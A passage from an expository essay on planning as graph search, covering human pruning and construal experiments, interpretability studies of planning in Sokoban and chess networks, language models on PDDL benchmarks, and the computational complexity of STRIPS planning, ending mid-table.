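Since the two models differ in both scoring and depth, this comparison doesn't show that depth made the difference. A separate experiment, in which Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to judge who would win each game before playing it, better isolates the effect of depth. When they changed only the depth of the one-move model, it fitted these judgements less well. The original model, which simulates roughly six quick games and uses their results, explained 81% of the variation between games, about as much as the noise in the answers allows.

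But people sometimes look further ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At each level, people's first attempts best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. So a fixed limit on human planning depth seems unlikely, even if most everyday choices require very little depth.

### Branches that people refuse to explore

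A depth limit cuts off every branch at the same depth. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people also stop searching a particular branch when they come to a large loss on it. Their 46 participants learned a graph of six states, in which two buttons led from each state to two others. Each move gained or lost a fixed amount, and participants had to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences.

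The largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group, and a gain of 140 could follow it. In the group with the loss of 70, taking the loss and then the gain leaves the player 70 ahead. A player who stops thinking ahead at the loss counts that path as −70 and looks for another.

A model that searches every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices. It did better if the search could stop at any step with some probability, and better again if stopping was more likely after a large loss. The estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere for 40 of the 46 people. People disliked losses somewhat more than they liked equal gains, but this didn't account for the pruning. A model that learned action values by habit, without searching a tree, fitted far worse.

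Unlike A* with an admissible heuristic, the human rule can miss the best path. In the group with losses of 140, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the loss, so pruning saved effort without losing money. In the other two groups pruning cost people money, but they pruned just as much, which is why Huys and colleagues call it a reflex.

Participants showed a second reflex when they had one move left. In one state, they could gain 20 or lose 20, and they chose the loss about 40% of the time. The losing move led to a state from which they could usually collect a large reward, but they had no moves left to collect it. They treated a means as if it still had value after the end was out of reach, as a model-free system would. The best model included both this attraction and pruning, and it predicted 91% of choices.

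In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 61 people and again found pruning, but they did not replicate two other results. Adding the attraction to previously rewarding states no longer improved the model enough to justify the extra complexity, and pruning was unrelated to depression, although in the 2012 experiment healthy people with more depressive symptoms (all mild) had pruned more. Faulkner and colleagues used only the loss of 140, where pruning is harmless, so their replication doesn't show whether people also prune when it is harmful. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* used the loss of 70 and found that a model with pruning fitted much better than one without, and that people with the disorder pruned more.

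In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, people also ignored branches that they were unlikely to reach, so large losses aren't the only trigger for pruning.

It is less clear what happens to a branch after a planner cuts it. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) proposes that people use action values stored from past experience in place of the parts of the tree they don't explore. But when Huys and colleagues used learned values in place of the missing branches, their model didn't improve enough to justify the addition.

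### Choosing the map

All these models give the player a fixed graph and ask how much of it the player searches. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked whether people simplify the graph itself. They call a simplified version of a task a *construal*. Each construal c includes some of the obstacles to a plan and leaves out the rest. Its value is

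VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is how well this plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of obstacles the construal includes.

Suppose the city has closed the streets from A to G and from D to E. The courier can remember both closures, one, or neither, and each one they remember counts as an extra minute.

| Closures in the construal | Planned route | Result on the real streets | Total cost |
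|---|---|---|---|
| None | Through A | Stuck at A | Never arrives |
| D→E only | Through A | Stuck at A | Never arrives |
| A→G only | Through B | 8 minutes | 9 |
| Both | Through B | 8 minutes | 10 |

The best construal includes the closure between A and G and leaves out the other. The courier's map is then wrong about D, but the error never affects the plan.

In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated 12 mazes on a screen, with seven obstacles per maze. Afterwards they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include. The same was true when the obstacles vanished as soon as people started moving, so that they had to plan the whole route in advance.

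To test whether people simply notice whatever lies near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes with obstacles that were far from the best path but important for choosing it. They then showed people two possible positions and asked which had contained an obstacle. The model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were. It remained predictive after the researchers accounted for the answers of two control groups. One group had looked at the same patterns without planning a route, and the other had followed a trail of crumbs along somebody else's route.

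In another version, each obstacle stayed hidden until the person moved the mouse over it. People uncovered more of the obstacles that were relevant according to the model, and looked at them for longer. Ho and colleagues compared their account with ten other predictors, including ones based on search. On each of the nine measures, removing their predictor worsened the fit the most or second most.

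To find the best construal of a seven-obstacle maze, the researchers' program solved the maze for all 2⁷ = 128 sets of obstacles. This is much more work than solving the full maze once, which makes the theory awkward as a description of thinking. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people try every set, and they leave open how people find good construals.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes a process that needs less computation, in which people build the representation while they mentally simulate the route. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, this model's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what people uncovered, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original theory. These experiments favor the new model because people had to discover the obstacles one at a time, but the result still suggests that simplifying the map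 and searching it may be a single process. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that where people direct their visual attention in the maze also affects which obstacles they represent.

An observer who computes the best search through the full maze has modelled a different graph from the one the person searches. Simon and Newell made this point about problem spaces, and the maze experiments let researchers measure which parts of the problem a person has included in their mental representation.

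### Plans as resources

Some critics think the search account is wrong about what plans are for. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system interpreted each person's actions as steps in a plan for the copying job, but it could detect only a few of those actions and often misinterpreted what people were doing when they ran into trouble. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource for acting and for explaining what they did, but that plans don't determine their actions. Her best-known example is a canoeist who studies some rapids and decides on a route between the rocks. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position, but once in the water the canoeist has to respond to each current.

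Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied to Suchman in 1993 that a system that manipulates symbols can also respond to its surroundings while it acts. In state-graph terms, a canoeist with a policy has an action for each state the current might carry the boat into. Seeing someone depart from a plan is weak evidence for Suchman's view, because a planner that searches again after every surprise would also depart from its original plan.

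The laboratory tasks do show that people can choose a sequence of actions in advance. In half of the trials in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, people had to enter a whole sequence before seeing where any of it led, and the people in Ho's experiment got through mazes they could no longer see. But pressing a key takes no skill and always has the same effect, whereas Suchman was writing about situations where the details matter and nobody can specify them beforehand.

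A fairer test would let some canoeists study the rapids and give others no preview, then change the rapids slightly before both groups paddle them. If the plan guides the details of their paddling, the group that studied should do better where the water is unchanged and make mistakes recognisably based on the plan where it has changed. If the plan only gets them into position, the two groups should handle each rock about equally well when they reach it from the same place. The second result would still fit the search account if "reach the gap on the left" counted as one action, but the account would then not explain how the canoeist does this.

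### Planning as a learned practice

According to another view, what we call long-term planning is a set of separate practices that people pick up from each other. Many school leavers choose a university because people around them do so at that age, and few compare the lives that different choices would lead to. Practices that happen to serve a goal tend to bring success and status, so others copy them. After many generations, people's behaviour looks goal-directed even if nobody is searching for a path to the goal.

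The best argument for this view is that delayed rewards are hard to learn from by trial and error, whereas copying other people is easy. Someone who orders a cake for next week takes thousands of other actions before it arrives, so they would struggle to work out from experience which one led to the cake. But a planner doesn't have to learn this by trial and error either. Somebody can tell them that the bakery delivers a week after an order, which adds an edge to their state graph. People can therefore learn a model to search from others as easily as they can learn a ready-made habit.

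Geffner answers a related claim, that the mind is a collection of specialised modules, by pointing out that something has to decide which module to use, and that this mechanism can't itself be specialised. A defender of learned practices can reply that each situation triggers the practice people most associate with it. That may be enough when one practice fits, but it is harder to see how it would produce a five-move sequence through an unfamiliar graph, which many of Huys's participants found. The new games are weaker evidence for search because they resemble games people already know, and blocking an opponent's line could easily be a habit carried over from noughts and crosses.

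However, these tasks last minutes, and the view is mainly about decisions that take years to play out. People may search a maze and still choose a career by imitation. Search could also itself be a practice. A child who learns from a chess teacher to ask "and then what will they do?" has picked up a social habit of searching a tree.

Outcome devaluation could help separate the two accounts here as well. Suppose people in a town always book wedding halls a year ahead because the halls fill up, and the town then builds ten more. People who understood the reason should start booking later as soon as they hear the news, while people who only learned the custom should carry on until they notice others changing. A harder test would give people several facts they have never seen combined and a goal months away for which their community has no custom. If they can combine the facts into a plan that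 works, they can't have copied the whole sequence of steps from others.

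## Do trained neural networks contain a planner?

A designer chooses a neural network's layout, and training then adjusts its *weights*, which may number in the billions, until its outputs score well. In most networks, nobody writes in a search procedure. If a trained network solves planning problems, its weights may implement a search, or they may store many separate rules with much the same effect, like the habitual courier's memorised turns. Behavioural measures such as MEG can't distinguish the two if they lead to the same choices.

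### Why training might favour search

John Wentworth argued that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. He also expects training on varied problems to produce *general-purpose search*, a process that takes in a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. A* is a small example, because it accepts any start and any destination.

1. Training tends to find compact solutions. If a solution uses only a few of the weights, the others can take almost any value, so more of the possible settings implement it.
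2. When the problems vary, the most compact way to do well is to reuse a few general parts instead of storing a special part for each problem.
3. Search also creates problems of its own. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to somewhere in between, and a procedure that accepts new goals can find that one too. Even a network with a single final goal therefore has a use for such a procedure.

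Suppose a city has 1,000 places, with three streets leaving each. A courier who memorises the next turn for every combination of location and destination has to remember up to 999,000 turns. A map of the city has only 3,000 streets, and a procedure for searching it takes a few lines of code, whatever the city's size.

But search takes more computation to run. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, explains why this matters for *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models. Information passes once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits the number of steps in a calculation. Each layer also has its own weights, so if a search has to evaluate positions at ten different stages, the network has to learn the evaluation ten times. That weakens the argument from compactness, since ten copies of a short procedure may take up as much room as a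 long list of rules. The post concedes that transformers may just use "a giant bag of heuristics".

Ivan Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov calls a program search-like if it enumerates possible actions and evaluates their consequences. A* qualifies because it evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems. People working on a hard problem may evaluate a few dozen and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, which he would call "not very search-like". He also objects that Wentworth's definition covers every kind of optimisation, including Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without trying any candidates.

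Wentworth replies that enumeration is only the crudest form of search. A* doesn't generate and compare complete routes to Seattle either, since it builds up answers to smaller problems. He thinks many sceptics picture search as proposing whole plans and discarding most of them, and conclude that training won't select for something so inefficient.

The example of people supports both sides. If people solve hard problems while evaluating only a few dozen candidates, a capable network may not need search in Vendrov's sense. But people can also take on jobs they have never done before, which a store of rules for old jobs doesn't explain. The compactness argument seems most plausible for a network that faces varied problems and can apply the same layers repeatedly, so it only has to learn a procedure once.

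### Recognising a search that nobody designed

Anyone can point to the goal, the estimates and the list of states waiting to be expanded in a handwritten A* program, but a trained network doesn't label its parts. "Searching for Search" describes how hard it is to say what to look for in one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines search as looking through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This is stricter than defining search as narrowing many possibilities down to a few, which would include an image classifier turning millions of possible pictures into the answer "cat". But a learned search might not contain anything that looks like a plan. A chess network could search through threats it has to answer instead of moves, and a person planning a long trip can decide to book a flight before choosing a destination. It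 is also unclear what form a goal would take inside a network, or how it would guide the rest of the calculation.

Researchers usually start with a *probe*, a simple model that they train to predict something from the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. A successful probe shows that the information can be predicted from the activations, but the network may not use it. The probe may also rely on a correlated feature. One trained to predict whether a chess king is safe, for example, might detect how many pieces are left. A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. This can also mislead, because changing one feature may disturb others that depend on it. If neither method finds a plan, the network may still store one in a form that the probe can't read.

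### Recovering a map from an agent's choices

A planner needs a world model as well as a search procedure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has a world model, in the sense that an observer can reconstruct it from the agent's choices.

The theorem assumes a finite set of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually be at C, then be at G at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It needs no reward function, but it must satisfy a limit on its regret, which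 is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best policy achieves it),

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. An observer can then estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer does this by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a diversion sends the courier from S to B instead of A one time in ten, and extra streets lead back to S from everywhere. To learn this probability, the observer picks a number k and sets a goal that the courier can meet in two ways. It can drive to B first and then be diverted on at most k of 20 attempts to drive from S to A, or it can drive to C first and then be diverted on more than k of them. The first street the courier takes shows which bet it has chosen.

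| k | Chance of at most k diversions | Chance of more than k | Better first street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | S→C |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | S→C |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | S→B |

The observer raises k from 0 until the courier switches from C to B. A perfect courier switches at 2, which gives an estimate of 2/20 = 0.1. A courier with a failure rate of 0.2 must also switch at 2, because at every other value of k the worse bet falls too far short of the better one. A courier with a failure rate of 0.4 may switch at 1, which would give an estimate of 0.05. A goal with twenty attempts has depth 41, and for that depth the theorem limits the error to 0.075 when δ is 0.2.

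If the agent can handle long enough goals, the estimate can be made as accurate as the observer likes, even if the agent often fails. Very rare transitions are an exception in practice, because an agent can mostly ignore them and still meet the condition. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that only pursues goals one step away need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it only has to pick the action most likely to work, without estimating how likely it is to work.

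In a test with 20 states and five actions, the trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to it. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the result requires a failure rate δ below 1/2. One of the two bets always comes true, so an agent that picks between them by flipping a coin wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy. That agent would meet the condition with δ = 1/2, but its choices would reveal nothing about the map.

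Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent searches its model. Suppose an agent looks up its actions in a table that lists the right action for every goal up to depth 41 in every possible situation. This agent meets the theorem's condition, and asking it the same questions still recovers the map, even though the agent never searches. In practice the table would be far too large to store, so the compactness argument gives some reason to expect a network to hold the information in a more map-like form, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The theorem also implies little about a network that does only one thing well, such as playing a single game.

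### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network was *recurrent*, meaning it applied the same layers repeatedly and carried activations from one move to the next. It solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra time before the first move. Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that calculates in some other way.

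Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of this type that applies its three layers three times per move. Its activations form a grid that matches the board. For each square, one probe used the activations to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did much better than probes that received only the picture of the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

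The routes also changed in ways that look like planning. Some grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when a wall blocked the way. Bush and colleagues also made the player wait for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of calculation. As it waited, the probes' predictions of its later actions became steadily more accurate.

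Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built 200 levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. They altered the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long route. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. For boxes, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random changes of the same size produced the long route in about 30% of attempts for players and 4% to 32% for boxes.

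In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a similar network with 1.29 million weights. They used difficult levels from a standard collection and tried to change individual steps of the plan. The prediction scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both false alarms and misses.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Behaviour followed the change, on average | Best case |
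|---|---|---|---|
| Where each box will go | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the player will go | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but changing the representation it read had little effect, so its accuracy alone would have been misleading. By contrast, the probe for the box plan could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing this plan often changed the movements to match. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have trapped a box against a wall. For this reason, the best-case column counts a success if the researchers could redirect the box in at least one direction that didn't trap it. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

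The network also often walked the player in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to plan. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

It is less clear whether any of this is search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan or held several plans at once. The benefit of extra time also didn't depend on how many states A* had to expand to solve a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. Bush and colleagues, however, thought the planning they observed strongly resembled a search that works from both ends.

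The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly worked out the calculation, which helps to explain how both could be right. Particular sets of activations store the moves planned at each square. The weights between them encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. These weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another path.

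A calculation like this needn't store whole plans side by side. Bellman–Ford doesn't store them either when it runs backwards from G. It only passes numbers between neighbouring places, but few people would deny that it finds shortest paths by searching a graph. The Sokoban network plans, if planning means using a model to build and repair a plan before acting. But it isn't general-purpose in Wentworth's sense. Its goal is always to put boxes on targets, even though the targets move from level to level, and nobody has shown that the same weights could plan for a different kind of goal.

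### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for planning in a network that wasn't trained for this research. The network comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines it with a handwritten tree search. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone. It is a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in a single pass, and it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

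Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't, since these were the most likely to require thinking ahead. In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, it should internally represent the player's second move before it makes the first.

A probe could predict that second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers ran it on each position and on a slightly altered version, then copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability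 of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any of the 61 squares unconnected with the change or the player's two moves averaged 0.55.

They also found a connection that often carried information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. The network computes the strengths of about 1.5 million such connections for every position. Setting this one's strength to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

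When Jenner and colleagues changed the network's internal representation, it chose worse moves. This intervention is weaker than the one in the Sokoban study, because it removes information about the future move without replacing it with a different plan. A more direct test would insert a different second move and check whether the network then chose the first move that prepares for it. The evidence also concerns one line of play, so it doesn't show that the network compares several lines, as a tree search would.

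The results also depend on the choice of puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The results were weaker for the other puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

Even when a network looks ahead, other learned tendencies may decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to test whether the look-ahead breaks down there, and argues that learned priors override it instead. A network can therefore contain both look-ahead and a bag of heuristics.

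### Language models on formal planning problems

In 2023 and 2024, several studies found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. A common set of test problems involved stacking at most five blocks, with optimal plans of no more than 16 steps. Disguising the names of the objects and actions made the models fail almost completely, which suggested that they relied on familiar words.

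Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show how much this has changed. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest block-stacking problems had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models received each problem in PDDL and had one attempt, without tools. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, they also ran LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, for up to 30 minutes per problem. In a second test, they replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

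| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The results varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. With normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But Scorpion Maidu solved more of the problems about coordinating planetary rovers (31 to Gemini's 16) and more of the Sokoban problems (22 to 15).

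Disguising the names doesn't completely rule out memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, including Sokoban and the block problems, but never recognised the other four. With the names disguised, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had depended heavily on recognising a domain, its score should have dropped more in the domains it didn't recognise.

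The classical planners still have some clear advantages. They run on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and often finish in seconds, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips. The comparison accepted valid plans of any length, but classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan, and no language model can guarantee finding it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro already performs general-purpose search over a fair range of formal problems by Wentworth's definition, which concerns inputs and outputs. These scores don't show whether it meets Vendrov's definition, because some of the problems can be solved without search. In the block problems, for example, the model often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. This method works from any starting position and never involves comparing two plans.

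The models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word they produce becomes input for the next, so they can carry out many more steps than a single pass through the layers allows. They could search in the text by writing down a possible move, finding a problem and trying another. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when the names were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 *tokens* (words or parts of words). It may have been searching more, but it may also have been working harder to keep track of meaningless names.

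Corrêa and colleagues read this text but didn't examine the models' activations. To test whether the written search produces the answer, an experimenter could change one step, such as the rejection of a move, and see whether the final plan changes to match. To test for planning within a single pass, the experimenter would have to find a later action in the activations, replace it, and check whether the model's earlier actions now prepare for the new one, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban.

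## What happens when there are too many states to list?

The largest block-stacking problem in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues has 477 blocks, which can form a single tower in more than 10¹⁰⁷² different orders. No computer could store a graph with a node for each order. Even a few hundred yes-or-no facts can describe too many states to list, because n facts describe 2ⁿ states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Anything the agent has to remember about its route, such as the courier's open promises, multiplies the number further.

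In their lecture slides *Planning*, Rajaratnam and Thielscher (2017) describe a dock with five locations, three robot carts, 100 containers and three piles, and put the number of states at 10²⁷⁷. That total seems to include arrangements that can't occur, since 100 different containers can stand in three piles in about 5 × 10¹⁶¹ ways, and the carts add comparatively little. Either way, there are too many states to list. A computer that checked a billion states a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10²⁵.

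### Rules instead of a list

Instead of listing every state, a planner can store the initial state and a rule for each action, then generate other states as the search reaches them. A* works as before, except that it expands a state by applying every action whose precondition holds there. The rules determine the graph, just as the rules of chess determine positions nobody has ever reached. An agent with a realistic problem has a graph of states only in the sense that it has such rules.

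*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011; first published in 1999) calls a model *extensional* if it names every state and *intensional* if it describes states by their features. In operations research, an analyst often limits the number of states by choosing the features by hand and leaving out any that seem irrelevant. AI planners are meant for users without that expertise, so they have to handle more facts than the problem needs.

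Some ways of writing the rules are more compact than others. In *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, the delivery robot needs four STRIPS actions for "move clockwise", one for each starting location, because the effects of a STRIPS action can't depend on where the robot is. If every action except washing makes the robot dirty, a STRIPS description has to list "dirty" under each of those actions. Writing rules for each fact instead of each action allows this to be stated once, but also requires rules for when facts stay the same.

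However short the description is, the search may still be long.

### How hard planning can get

Dijkstra's algorithm takes little more time than reading the graph. But if the input is a set of rules, the graph can be exponentially larger than the input, and so can the plan. Suppose there are n switches in a row, all off. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. There is never more than one legal move, and n short rules describe the whole problem. But getting all the switches on takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which for 30 switches is over a billion.

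Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes. Planning belongs to this class because a program can check whether a plan exists without storing one.

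1. If N is 1, it checks whether X and Y are the same or one action leads from X to Y.
2. Otherwise, it goes through every possible state Z as a halfway point.
3. For each Z, it uses the same procedure to check whether half the steps are enough to get from X to Z and the other half from Z to Y.

With 100 yes-or-no facts, a shortest plan has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, because it never visits a state twice. The program halves this limit 100 times, so it has to store about 100 halfway states of 100 bits each, or a little over a kilobyte. But it could need more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ checks.

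"Complete" means that no problem in PSPACE is harder. Bylander shows this by translating any computation with limited memory into a STRIPS problem whose actions represent the machine's possible moves. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore also solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

The problem is still PSPACE-complete if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Finding a plan becomes easy if preconditions only require facts to be true and effects only make facts true, as in the relaxed problems without delete lists, but finding the *shortest* plan is still NP-hard.

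Bylander concludes from this that an intractable theory can't explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. That is a good objection to the claim that people or machines can solve every planning problem anyone could describe, but a weaker one to planning as such. A worst-case result means that some problems in the class are hard, but it doesn't show how common they are or whether a courier will ever meet one. The courier's own map is also a STRIPS problem, and A* solves it by expanding two states. Bylander accepts theories on which agents solve most problems efficiently and fail on the rest. Anyone who defends the planning model this way still has to explain which problems are easy, and should expect agents to fail on the others.

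### What planners solve

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, all three classical planners solved all 45 elevator problems, but each solved fewer than half of the Sokoban problems. Even picking the best system for each of the eight domains would solve only 284 of the 360 problems with normal names.

The blocks problems have enormous graphs, but someone who knows the procedure of unstacking every block first hardly has to search. *GenePlan* (2026) tries to find such procedures automatically. A language model writes programs that each solve a whole domain, and an evolutionary process improves them. A program scores 1 on a problem if its plan is as good as the best one, less if the plan is worse, and 0 if it finds none. The average over eight domains was 0.91, against 0.93 for the classical planner Fast Downward with 30 minutes per problem. But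 the model was much worse at writing working programs when meaningful names were removed from the descriptions, and each new domain needs a new program.

### Why almost perfect estimates may not be enough

For optimal plans, one might hope to avoid most of the graph with a better heuristic. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, show that this often fails even if the heuristic is better than anyone could realistically expect. They consider the estimate

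h(s) = max(h\*(s) − c, 0),

where h\*(s) is the true distance to goal and c is a small constant, such as 1. Let C be the cost of an optimal plan. To be sure that no cheaper plan exists, A* has to expand every state whose f is below C. Along an optimal plan, the cost so far plus the true remaining cost is always C. With this heuristic, f is therefore below C at every state before the goal, and A* has to expand all the states on all the optimal plans.

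On the courier's map this does no harm, because there is only one optimal route and A* still expands just S and A. But suppose a two-armed robot has to carry 16 balls from one room to another. The problem has 10,092,544 reachable states, and an optimal plan has 47 actions. The robot can take the balls in any order and pair them in any way, so almost every arrangement with an even number of balls in each room is part of some optimal plan. In an earlier version of the paper, Helmert and Röger (2007) found that A* must expand 5,046,269 states with an error of 1, and all but 34 of the reachable states with an error of 3. Adding two balls multiplies these numbers by about five.

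The result seems to contradict Pohl's 1977 proof that A* needs only a linear number of expansions if its heuristic has constant error. That proof assumes a single goal state and only one path to each state. Planning problems usually have many paths to the same state, because actions that don't affect each other can come in any order.

Even these heuristics probably can't be computed efficiently for harder domains. Helmert and Röger note that if a polynomial-time heuristic had constant error in any of the benchmark domains where finding optimal plans is NP-hard, then P would equal NP.

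Planners that don't have to find the shortest plan avoid the problem. At the time, one of them solved all 20 standard versions of the ball problem in a few milliseconds, while the best optimal planners could solve at most eight. The theorem also doesn't cover planners that use more than estimates to rule out states, for instance by treating the balls as interchangeable.

### Grouping states

In *Computing Perfect Heuristics in Polynomial Time*, Nissim, Hoffmann and Helmert group states together. They draw an edge from one group to another if any state in the first leads to a state in the second. The distance between two groups is then never more than the true distance from a state in one to a state in the other, so it is an admissible and consistent heuristic.

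The estimate is perfect if the states in each group are *bisimilar*, meaning that the goal holds in all of them or in none, and each action leads from all of them into the same group. "Ball 1 has moved" and "ball 2 has moved" belong in different groups because the next action is to pick up a different ball, so the number of groups is still exponential. But a heuristic needs only the length of the plan, so Nissim and colleagues ignore which action is which. Two states can then share a group if the robot is in the same place, it holds the same number of balls, and each room contains the same number of balls. For 16 balls, this reduces ten million states to 96 groups.

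Helmert, Haslum and colleagues (2014) describe a program that computes a heuristic without listing every state. It starts with one feature of the problem, groups its values where it can, then adds the next feature and groups again. In some domains, it finds a perfect heuristic in polynomial time. In most others, too many groups remain, so the program has to merge states that differ and accept a worse estimate. They report that these approximate versions were competitive with the best heuristics of the time.

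If a program considers only one feature, it may ignore a difference that matters later, when it considers others. For example, if it considers only a truck's position, it can merge two places that are equally far from the truck's start and destination, even though a parcel may be waiting at only one of them.

Grouping states can also hide a difference the agent cares about. Suppose roadworks slow both streets through A to 4 minutes each. The routes through A and B now both take 8 minutes, and from either place a single street leads to G in 4 minutes. If only travel time matters, a planner can merge A and B without losing anything. But this courier wants the quickest route that disturbs at most 8 people, and driving through A disturbs 10. If the planner merges A and B, it has to record a number of people disturbed for the merged place.

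| People recorded for A and B together | Is the merged route permitted? | What the courier does |
|---|---|---|
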